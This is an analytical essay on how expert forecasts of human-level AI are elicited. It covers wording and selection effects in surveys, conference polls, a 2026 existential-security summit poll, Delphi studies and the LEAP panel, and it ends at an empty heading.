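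The versions also require different judgments from respondents. To give a year for 90%, a respondent has to treat HLMI as nearly certain to arrive eventually, or else write "never". A sceptic who is given dates can enter three low probabilities without committing to anything about the far future. This difference might make fixed-probabilities answers earlier, but nobody has tested that in these surveys. The most worrying explanation, which applies here too, is that people with no curve in mind will construct one from whatever numbers they are given.

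The organisers know of no good evidence about which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. This is a reasonable hedge but doesn't remove the error. The combined wait of 24 years is seven years too long if 17 years is the better estimate of what researchers believe, and ten years too short if 34 is.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of the tasks and occupations questions separately rather than averaging them. This makes sense if the questions describe different events. If they describe the same event in two ways, the argument for averaging applies to them too, and the 2047 forecast uses only the half of the evidence that points to an earlier date.

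### Do the gaps discredit the surveys?

The case against the surveys is that a forecast should express a belief about the world, so rewording the question should not change the answer. If the answer moves by 69 years when "task" becomes "occupation", the survey is measuring reactions to words. Grace and colleagues accept much of this, writing that large framing effects suggest that even the averaged answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

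They also cite a more extreme result from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds for other unlikely events. The experiment provides little evidence about the likely size of errors in timelines, because AI researchers are more used to numbers and timelines mostly involve middling probabilities, which people handle better than tiny ones. But it does show that people can give a precise-looking number without holding a firm belief.

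The wording effects are large enough to be a problem even for readers who trust the respondents. In 2023, the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions produced forecasts 17 years apart, a bigger difference than the well-known 13-year fall in the HLMI forecast since 2022. If the organisers had used only fixed years in one survey and only fixed probabilities in the next, the forecast could have shifted by that much without anyone changing their mind.

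They did not do that, and the best reply rests on this. As with selection bias, an error that stays constant, in years or in proportion, does not spoil comparisons between waves. Even the later half of the 2023 answers gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote to their review, calling the direction of change robust across definitions but the exact dates highly sensitive to wording.

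How well the reply works depends on whether the effect of wording stays constant. Since 2022 the effect has been nearly constant in proportional terms. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date 48 years earlier, but the time remaining until each date shrank by a little over a third. Between 2023 and 2024 the remaining times shrank by about a quarter and a fifth, respectively. Two random groups answering different questions thus reported changes of similar relative size, which would be surprising if their answers were only noise.

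The earlier waves fit less well. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Only 97 people answered the occupations question in 2016, so chance could explain the discrepancy. But a reader in 2022 would have concluded from one question that researchers' timelines were getting shorter and from the other that they were getting longer. The reply therefore justifies trusting large shifts that appear under both wordings, such as the one after 2022, but not small ones.

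Comparisons within a single survey wave are also more reliable when the questions share a format. The questions about narrow tasks do, so the order in which respondents expect AI to manage those tasks may be informative. Comparing one of those tasks with HLMI is riskier, as the forecast for unsolved mathematics shows.

A researcher may understand very well which abilities current systems lack and still be bad at estimating how many years it will take to develop them. In that case, the surveys would contain real information about whether experts think major abilities are missing, but the difference between a forecast of 2047 and one of 2057 would not deserve much weight.

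The surveys cannot provide a date unaffected by wording that could be used to correct their other results. Grace and colleagues note that their HLMI result resembles other judgement-based forecasts, whose medians ranged from 2039 to 2060, while their date for full automation is much later than all of them. This is at best slight evidence for the HLMI date, because the other forecasts mostly concern general or transformative AI, not occupations, and so may share whatever makes the HLMI answers early.

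### A show of hands

If the chair of a meeting asks for a show of hands on who expects AGI by 2040 without defining AGI, some people will think of tasks and others of jobs. Some will think of a laboratory demonstration and others of machines in ordinary use. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 55% chance may raise a hand along with someone who is certain of it, while someone who gives it 45% does not. Specifying a date may also affect the result, because people who are given one tend to make later forecasts than people who choose their own.

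A show of hands at a closed meeting has all the problems of the surveys, but everyone hears the same question, so nobody can estimate how much its wording mattered. If 60% raise their hands, another reasonable wording might have produced 30% or 80%.

A chair could easily improve the poll by writing down a definition, as standing panels do, and asking for probabilities on paper. Handing out two versions of the question at random would also test whether the wording affects the answers. With forty people, each version would get only twenty answers, enough to detect a very large effect but not to measure it well. Whoever reports the result should at least include the exact question.

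## Polls taken at conferences and invitation-only meetings

Some meeting organisers have polled attendees with voting devices, paper forms or emailed questionnaires and kept the results, whereas a show of hands leaves little to check afterwards. These polls reach people whom a mailing list of published authors would miss, such as company founders and grantmakers. They also have a selection effect, because everyone at the meeting chose to attend and, at some meetings, had to be invited first.

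### Early polls, 2006 to 2011

In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer workshop where AI research began under that name. The guests included all living participants of the 1956 event, a set of graduate students with US defence research funding, and a few theorists. They answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained the counts from the organisers and report them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years", another 50 (41%) chose "never", and the other 23 chose a date within 50 years.

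Luke Muehlhauser, whose doubts appear in AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, suspects that many of the voters were college students, and thinks that some may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness. Another vote on the same day supports the second point. When the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, only 15 of 110 voters said "never", and 46% gave a date within 50 years. Thirteen fewer people voted on this question, which is too few to explain the drop from 50 "never" votes to 15. So at least some voters thought that a simulation of human thought was possible but that machines would never reproduce "every aspect" of intelligence. The 41% "never" vote is therefore poor evidence of how many people there thought human-level AI impossible in any practical sense.

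Polls at the AGI conferences, a series for people working directly towards artificial general intelligence, produced much earlier dates. At the 2009 conference, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and a third author gave a paper questionnaire to 21 attendees, who were not anonymous. The median forecasts gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person) by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median year for a 50% chance was 2030 for passing a third-grade exam and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel prize.

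AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes the group as mostly active AI researchers, including six doctoral students, along with a patent attorney and a few others. Some attendees asked which Turing test the organisers meant, and the organisers told them to think of an hour-long version, since a chatbot might pass a five-minute test by trickery. Asking people in person allowed this clarification, but the printed question stayed the same, so attendees who didn't ask may have had the five-minute test in mind.

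Two more polls followed in 2011. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed two questions to people who had attended that year's AGI conference, and 60 replied. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* (2018), nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100. At the Winter Intelligence Conference, 35 people (41% of those asked) filled in an anonymous paper form about human-level machine intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, gives their median estimates as a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150.

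At AI@50, 7% of voters chose a date within 25 years. Five years later, nearly half of the AGI conference's respondents chose one within 19 years. The questions differed, and the field had made some progress, but neither seems enough to explain the gap. It's more likely that the AGI conferences attracted people who already thought AGI was close enough to be worth working on.

### One questionnaire for four groups

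In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent the same short online questionnaire to two sets of conference attendees and two groups chosen in other ways, which makes the groups' answers easier to compare. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than the AI Impacts definition of HLMI.

| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
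|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two linked AGI conferences, December 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
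| All groups | about 550 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Each year is the median answer for its group. The figure people usually quote, 2040, is the AGI attendees' median, while the other groups gave 2048 or 2050. AGI attendees made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, so their answers strongly influenced the combined result. The unweighted average of the four group medians is 2047.

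Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, objects to polls that select respondents by criteria such as attendance at AI@50. It prefers the most-cited authors, who were not selected for their interest in the question. Their median 50% year was ten years later than the AGI attendees', but the means were almost the same (2072 for the most-cited authors and 2073 for the AGI attendees) because a few AGI attendees gave very late dates. Müller and Bostrom describe participants in the philosophy conference as often critical of claims that progress in AI will be easy, yet the participants' median was slightly earlier than that of the most-cited authors.

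The strongest critics may have stayed out of the poll. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had given a keynote at the conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. To find out what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited list, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. Two of them, both from the most-cited list, expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median, and the third expected it much later. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that sceptics were staying away, but three responses are too few to provide much evidence either way.

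The published medians in the last column of the table are also too early, because they leave out the 28 of 170 respondents who answered "never" for a 90% chance. If those 28 are counted as later than any date, the median moves to the 60th percentile of the 142 who named a year.

Later accounts introduced further errors. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* attributes the forecasts of 2022, 2040 and 2075 to the most-cited authors, but these are the figures for all 170 respondents. The mistake makes the most-cited authors appear to have expected human-level AI ten years sooner than they did.

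### Puerto Rico, Stockholm and Prague

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, polled AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the conference private. The institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives 2045 as the median year for at least a 50% chance of human-level AI, though some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, describes the poll in almost the same words in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) but gives a median of 2055. One figure may be a mistake, or the two may come from different ways of counting. The institute's *AI FAQ* reports that most of the AI researchers present put the odds of human-level AI this century above 50%, which is consistent with both medians. It's safest to cite the median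 as "around the middle of the century".

The best evidence about how much the choice of conference matters comes from the summer of 2018. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, put identical questions to attendees of two mainstream conferences in Stockholm, ICML and IJCAI, and of a conference on human-level AI in Prague. They approached people at random, collected 406 email addresses and sent each person a link. In all, 164 people finished the questionnaire, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. (These counts give completion rates of 42% and 37.5%. The paper prints 37.5% for Stockholm and 50.6% for Prague, which cannot be right.)

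Respondents forecast when AI could feasibly match a typical human on a given share of all the tasks that people are currently paid to do. The questions did not use the terms AGI or human-level AI. Some questions allowed many specialised systems to divide the work, and others required a single, broadly capable system.

| Share of tasks | Kind of AI | Median wait for a 50% chance, all respondents | Prague wait as a fraction of Stockholm wait |
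|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many specialised systems | 10 years | 0.69 |
| 90% | Many specialised systems | 25 years | 0.51 |
| 90% | One broad system | 32.5 years | 0.50 |
| 99% | Many specialised systems | 50 years | 0.54 |
| 99% | One broad system | 50 years | 0.46 |

The last column follows from a regression by Gruetzemacher and colleagues that adjusts for job, region and gender. It estimates how attending the Prague conference is related to the logarithm of a person's forecast wait. For the hardest scenario the coefficient is −0.774, and e^(−0.774) ≈ 0.46, so the typical wait in Prague was a little under half as long. The difference is statistically significant in every row except the first, where it narrowly misses the usual threshold. (For the last row, the combined curve of all respondents reaches 50% after 56 years instead of 50, which is where the 2074 in AI Impacts' list comes from.)

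Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found the Prague attendees less uncertain, measuring uncertainty by the number of years between a person's 10% and 90% dates. This probably follows from the attendees' earlier forecasts, because halving the wait until each date also halves the number of years between the dates. In the two 99% scenarios, the attendees' spread was smaller than the others' by almost exactly the same proportion as their wait, so they were about as uncertain as the others relative to how soon they expected the event.

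The average forecast depends heavily on which conference is polled, but the conference predicts little about any one attendee's forecast. The regression's factors together explained between 6% and 16% of the variation in the median forecasts. A randomly chosen attendee in Prague could easily have had a longer timeline than one in Stockholm.

The organisers of the Prague conference also took a much rougher poll. Robitzski reports in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* that 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years, another 28% expected it within twenty, and 2% said never. These figures leave a third of the answers unaccounted for. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) gives the first group as "nearly 40%" and its answer as "within five to ten years", which would exclude anyone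 who expected human-level AI in under five years.

Both articles present the result as the view of experts or industry leaders. But Rosa (2018), in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, writes that over 500 people came and that the programme included a track for a wider audience. His company, GoodAI, organised the conference and took the poll together with SingularityNET, a start-up run by Ben Goertzel. Both companies were trying to build general AI. GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) describes the poll much more modestly than the press did, as a "practice survey" for a later study of public opinion.

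### The Summit on Existential Security, 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risks, such as human extinction. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees about AGI. They described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers on existential risks and AI safety, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication.

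They defined AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The rest of the wording closely follows the AI Impacts question about full automation of labour, which covers all occupations.

| | 50% chance of AGI | 25% chance of AGI (optional question) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 59 | 48 |
| Median year | 2033 | 2030 |
| Middle half of answers | 2031–2036 | 2028–2031 |
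| Earliest and latest answers | 2027–2045 | 2026–2040 |

Thirteen people (22%) gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and 43 (73%) gave it that chance by 2035. Several noted that the definition includes physical work. One, who expected robots to be the limiting factor, would have moved the dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

Nobody at the summit gave a 50% year later than 2045. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, published researchers gave full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2098. In an online discussion of the summit results, one participant suggested that much of the difference between such surveys comes from changing "all" to "90%". Another thought the main reason was who was asked.

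The gap is probably due less to the different wording than to who was invited. In the 2018 conference answers, raising the share of tasks from 90% to 99% at most doubled the median wait. As a rough test, doubling the summit's median wait of about seven years gives 2040, and doubling it again to allow for the last one percent gives 2054, which is still more than forty years before 2098. However, the last few jobs might be far harder to automate than this allows for, and the AI Impacts respondents had also just been thinking about jobs that resist automation.

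The summit poll also did not ask for a year at any probability above 50%, so its results do not show how many respondents thought that AGI might never arrive.

### Invitations, reading lists and missing answers

*Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) describes an earlier edition of the meeting, which the organisers aimed at professionals working on existential risks directly or indirectly, for example by making grants. If they used similar criteria in 2026, a researcher who thought AGI was a century away would have had little chance of an invitation and little reason to accept one. This could happen without anyone screening guests for their timelines, because careers in AI safety tend to attract people who expect AGI soon.

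A critic of the 2026 poll argued that the guest list was narrower still. The critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to one cluster of opinion, recommended memos by some of its most central members, then polled the guests and presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed five groups that might be missing, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented.

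One of the organisers accepted that the event selected for people focused on existential risk. On the reading list, the organiser said that they had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and that some of the highlighted memos did less well than others. The organiser added that many attendees had probably completed the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, but did not have the complete data. Submission times could show whether they had.

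The reading list is a more serious problem for some of the poll's questions than for others. The critic's main example was the finding that 43 of the 59 wanted more resources to go towards preventing small groups of people from using AI to seize power, which some of the memos and talks had argued for. The critic did not claim that the reading list pushed anyone's AGI date in a particular direction. Many attendees must have had a date in mind already, so the choice of whom to invite matters more for the timeline answers than the memos do.

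Respondents' advice also varied with their timelines. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk that AI itself takes over, but this was almost entirely due to people whose 50% year was after 2032. Those with earlier dates leaned towards spending more, so a guest list with a different mix of timelines could have reversed the average recommendation.

It is also unclear how many attendees are missing from the results. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* gives a planned attendance of about 160 for that year's meeting. If the 2026 meeting was about that size, and all 59 respondents attended, about 101 attendees are missing, either because they did not answer or because they did not want their answers published. The share of all attendees who gave AGI a 50% chance by 2035 would then be between 27% (43 of 160), if none of the missing attendees did, and 90% (144 of 160),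 if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but with more than half of the attendees missing, the 59 answers alone are not enough to determine the attendees' median forecast, let alone the field's.

### How much a guest list can do

Suppose a share p of a field expects human-level AI soon, and those people are k times as likely as everyone else to end up in a room. Their share of the room is

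q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and k is 8, then q = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47%. Even if everyone answers honestly, nearly half of the people in the room would report an opinion that only one in ten people outside it hold.

The formula is simpler in odds, the ratio of people who expect human-level AI soon to people who don't. Selection multiplies the odds by k. In this example, the odds are 1 to 9 in the field and 8 to 9 at the meeting. An eightfold preference can result from several smaller ones, because the effects of separate filters multiply. If people who expect human-level AI soon are twice as likely as others to work on the subject, then twice as likely to be on the guest list, and then twice as likely to return the form, the combined factor is 8.

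Running the same formula backwards produces the last column below, which shows the share of a wider field that would give AGI a 50% chance by 2035, given that 73% of the summit's respondents did.

| How many times as likely to be in the room (k) | Room share if the field's share is 10% | Field share if the room's share is 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 73% |
| 2 | 18% | 57% |
| 4 | 31% | 40% |
| 8 | 47% | 25% |
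| 20 | 69% | 12% |

Nobody has measured k for the summit, so the poll is compatible with anything from a large majority to a small minority of the wider field. Sampling error matters much less. For 59 people chosen at random, the margin of error on 73% would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points, while a k of 8 makes a difference of 48 points. Inviting more people by the same criteria would reduce the sampling error but not the error due to k.

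To estimate k, organisers would need answers to the same question from people who did not attend. They could send it to a random sample of published researchers, or at least to people who declined the invitation. The 2018 survey came closest by using the same questionnaire at different kinds of conference.

The summit poll is still decent evidence of what 59 people who work on AI risk believed in early 2026, and their beliefs matter because some of them decide how to spend money and effort. A very different median in a later poll with the same question and similar invitations would also be informative. But it's a mistake to treat the 2033 figure as the view of AI experts in general.

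### Raised hands and private forms

In a show of hands, colleagues, employers and possible funders can see how each person votes, and people can look around before deciding. If some people in the minority vote with the majority to avoid standing out, the count exaggerates the size of the majority. Suppose 16 people in a room of 40 (40%) privately expect AGI by 2040. If a quarter of them go along with the majority, only 12 hands go up (30%). In a second room of 40, 24 people (60%) privately expect it. If a quarter of the 16 doubters raise their hands too, the count is 28 (70%). The show of hands would double the gap between the rooms, from 20 percentage points to 40.

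The quarter in this example is invented, and the conference polls don't measure it, because none of them asked the same people the same question both ways. At the 2009 AGI conference, where attendees signed their forms, the median was 2040. In the anonymous Winter Intelligence poll of 2011, it was 2050. Müller and Bostrom mention a significant overlap between the two groups, but one poll asked about a Turing test and the other about human-level machine intelligence. That difference could account for the ten-year gap even if nobody felt any pressure.

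Answering in public doesn't always produce agreement. On the last day of the Prague conference, the hosts encouraged speakers to call out a date for human-level AI. Robitzski records answers from "in five years or later" to "between 20 and 2,000 years", and one speaker named his sixtieth birthday, in December 2026. People on a stage may also prefer an amusing answer to a considered one. Rosa had said elsewhere that he was not predicting general AI in three years or in thirty. When he had to give a date, he said ten years, but added that he really had no idea.

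A private form hides respondents from one another, but not necessarily from the organisers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for each person's name, employer and job title. Müller and Bostrom promised anonymity in publication but gave most people an individual link, so they could tell who had replied. Being identifiable to the organisers probably matters little for a question about dates, unless the organisers are known to favour a particular answer or hand out grants.

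Forms also give people time to think and room for probabilities and comments, but many people never return them. Voting devices like those at AI@50 are a good compromise, since nobody can see a neighbour's choice and the organisers get an exact count immediately. They work less well if the chair shows each result before the next question, because everyone then learns what the majority thinks.

The timing of the vote may matter as much as the method. A private vote before the first talk records the views people arrived with, and a second vote at the end would show how much the meeting had changed them.

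## Standing panels and Delphi studies

In a Delphi study, people also vote privately before and after they learn what the others think, but instead of meeting, they read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons. Researchers at the RAND Corporation designed the method in the 1950s, hoping to get better forecasts from experts than a committee meeting would produce.

A standing panel also works without a meeting. Its organisers recruit a group once and send the same people questions repeatedly, so they can see who changes their mind and eventually score the forecasts.

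### The steps of a Delphi study

In a Delphi study of timelines for human-level AI, the organiser sends every panellist the same definition, and each replies privately with a forecast and reasons. The organiser then sends everyone the median, the quartiles (the limits of the middle half of the answers) and the anonymised reasons. In the classical version, only panellists whose answers fall outside the quartiles have to give reasons. Everyone then answers again, and may keep or change their forecast. When the answers stop changing much, usually after two or three rounds, the organiser takes the median or mean of the last round as the panel's forecast.

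Each step addresses a fault of open discussion. The table draws on Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), which reviews research on the Delphi method, and on a later experiment by Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong.

| Step | Fault of open discussion |
|---|---|
| Private first answers | Dominant people steer the group, and junior or less confident people keep their doubts to themselves |
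| Anonymous summary and reasons | People judge an argument by the status of whoever makes it, and hear mostly from the most talkative |
| Private revision | People who have taken a position in public lose face if they abandon it |
| Average and spread of the final answers | The group hurries towards a single answer, which hides any remaining disagreement |

None of these steps corrects for selection effects. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of risks rather than timelines, all 272 experts had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or produced at least three substantial works on it, and 228 had done both. Among those who named a type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% (nine people) at frontier AI companies. Anonymity lets such people disagree more freely, but it doesn't bring in anyone who thought the subject wasn't worth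 studying.

### Delphi groups against meetings

Rowe and Wright count five studies in which Delphi groups did better than ordinary meetings and one in which they did worse. Against a plain average of people who never interact, the count is twelve to two. (They are less consistent about ties with meetings. The abstract gives one, while the text gives two and a further study with mixed results. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), also gives two.)

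These counts are weaker evidence for Delphi than they appear. If Delphi made no difference and each study were a coin toss, Delphi would still come out ahead in at least five of six studies 11% of the time. It would come out ahead in at least twelve of fourteen less than 1% of the time, but only five of the twelve studies that favored Delphi reported a statistically significant improvement, and two of those five may have used the same data. The other seven gave Delphi qualified support, such as a lead on most questions or an advantage only under some conditions.

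Two of those conditions matter for timelines. In one study, further rounds made panels better at predicting when an event would occur but not whether it would, and a timeline depends on both. In another, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on facts from their own field and less accurate on other facts. Rowe and Wright also cite wider evidence that expertise helps people judge the present state of a field more than it helps them predict how it will change.

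Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, dropped two of the earlier studies because they had not measured the accuracy of numerical estimates. That left a count of three to one in Delphi's favour, and a result at least that favourable would occur by chance 31% of the time. For their own experiment, they randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, eleven for each method. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

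| Method | What the group did | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Two rounds of private estimates, with anonymous numbers and comments in between | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | Private estimates, a discussion, then private estimates again | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Anonymous trading in contracts whose final value was the correct answer | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meeting | Open discussion until the group settled on an estimate | 7.21 |

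The Delphi groups' average error was 22% smaller than the meetings', but the differences among the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than the meetings on two individual questions and significantly less accurate on none. It was also the only method that clearly improved on a simple average of the members' first estimates.

The students' impressions were a poor guide to accuracy. Those in meetings rated their groups as cooperative and agreeable but had the least confidence in the answers, while Delphi participants reported the most disagreement and the most confidence. Graefe and Armstrong suspect that people in the meetings sensed that members had not shared everything they knew.

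It's hard to say how far such results carry over to AI experts. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse outside the laboratory, where participants have bosses to please and know different things. Rowe and Wright raise the possibility that meetings do better there, because members of a real committee may care about the result and know whose judgement to trust, knowledge they can't use when answers are anonymous. One study in their review found Delphi better than discussion on almanac facts but worse on actual forecasts. No one can yet check the method on AGI itself because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. The experiments are a modest reason to prefer a Delphi study to an open discussion, but they provide almost no evidence of how accurate its AGI dates would be.

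The nominal group deserves more attention from conference organisers. It keeps the discussion that participants enjoy, requires only two rounds of paper forms, and did about as well as Delphi. Among earlier comparisons of the two methods, two favoured nominal groups, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference.

### Learning or conformity

Delphi panellists' forecasts usually converge from round to round. The panellists may have learned from one another's reasons or simply moved towards the majority. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, acknowledge that panellists can conform when they revise their forecasts, even though their answers are anonymous.

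Rowe and Wright compared different kinds of Delphi feedback in an experiment published in 1996. Some panellists answered again without any feedback, some saw the group's average, and others saw the members' reasons but no average. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. A Delphi study that sends back only a median therefore leaves out the panellists' reasons, which may be the most useful feedback, and seeing the median may put panellists under some of the group pressure that the method is supposed to remove.

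A panel's average can also improve if the people who know most stand firm while the rest move. Let h be the share of panellists who keep their first answer and E their average answer. The others start at an average of S and move a fraction w of the way towards the group's average, M. The new group average is

M′ = M + w h (1 − h) (E − S)

so it always shifts towards the people who stood firm. Suppose eight members of a panel of twenty stick to an average of 2060. The other twelve start at 2040 and move halfway to the group's average of 2048. They end at 2044, and the group's average becomes 2050.4. The panel now appears more united, and its forecast is 2.4 years later.

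Whether this is an improvement depends on why those eight stood firm. In Rowe and Wright's experiment, panellists who were more accurate in the first round changed their answers less, which moved the average closer to the truth. But another study found that confident people changed their answers less, and confidence is an unreliable sign of knowledge. Nobody can yet tell which panellists are more accurate about AGI timelines, so the same process could move a panel towards the views of its most stubborn members.

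Organisers of a Delphi study should publish the first-round answers along with the last. They should also report how many people dropped out between rounds, because if the dissenters leave, the panel will converge without anybody changing their mind. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to add rounds to try to force a consensus when panellists have good reasons to differ.

Some researchers recommend Delphi panels of five to twenty people. In trials with groups of three to eleven people, group size had no clear effect on accuracy, and beyond some point extra members add cost without making the average forecast more accurate. A panel of several hundred has other uses, such as comparing economists' forecasts with those of computer scientists.

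### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 as a three-year series of monthly surveys. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years towards its creation, under the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI. (Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving.)

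LEAP looks for people at the top of their fields, such as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy researchers. Of its 41 computer science professors, 30 work at top-20 institutions. The superforecasters earned their title in earlier geopolitical tournaments. Most members of the public on the panel took an active part in previous research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. The table compares the panel, as the institute described it at launch, with turnout for the second survey, as reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

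| Group | On the panel | Answered wave 2 (August–September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 |
| AI industry | 76 | 57 |
| Economists | 68 | 60 |
| Policy researchers | 119 | 97 |
| All experts | 339 | 277 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 |
| General public | 1,400 | 1,022 |

On these figures, about 82% of the experts answered, compared with 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey. The two rates measure different things because LEAP's experts had already agreed to take part. Most of the selection happened earlier, when the institute chose whom to approach and some of them accepted. Policy researchers make up 35% of the experts. Only 20 of the 339 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so LEAP adds few of the company staff whom mailed surveys miss.

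LEAP's panellists answer privately and explain their forecasts in writing. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations from the first three waves. But LEAP is not a Delphi study, because it doesn't show panellists a summary of the responses to each question and then ask it again. Most waves cover a new topic, such as robotics or the economy.

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. It asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Many individual answers changed more than these averages did, with 15% of participants moving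 up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one. A survey that drew a new sample each time could not have detected these individual changes.

### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP is supposed to find out who forecasts well, so it needs questions that somebody can eventually score. For this reason, the first wave gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked them to forecast what share of the panel would then choose each one as the closest match to reality. The forecast share for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute misreported as the chance of rapid progress.

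Yarrow Bouchard, the critic who first noticed the mistake, had earlier argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. Someone who expected much less had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have suggested that this was the least progress one could reasonably expect.

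One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that the panellists could understand this. The author argued that a longer list of scenarios would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse, and added that some people held the opposite view, that the slow scenario had already come true. That last point doesn't help the defence much, because if respondents disagree about whether a scenario describes the past or an ambitious future, the same answer can mean very different things.

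The confusion between a share of the panel and a probability is more serious. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute scores this question by squared error, which makes 36% her best answer even though she believes 23%. If it scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely.

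A respondent's own forecast is also hard to infer from her answer. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would imply that she gave rapid progress only a 4% chance. If she instead expected 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it was right and 5% when it was wrong, the same answer would imply a 20% chance. Many respondents probably didn't do this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios were three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted having misread the question.

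The institute defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct forecast of the scenario, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking about the panel is useful when a respondent is stubborn, because someone who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still say honestly what his colleagues will think. Karger also objected that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence and did not depend on this question.

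The institute is right that it needs questions it can score, but it could also ask the direct one. Panellists could first give their own probability for each scenario and then forecast the panel's verdict, much as the critique recommends. The second answer would also show how far each expert trusts the panel.

### The AGI forecast of 2026

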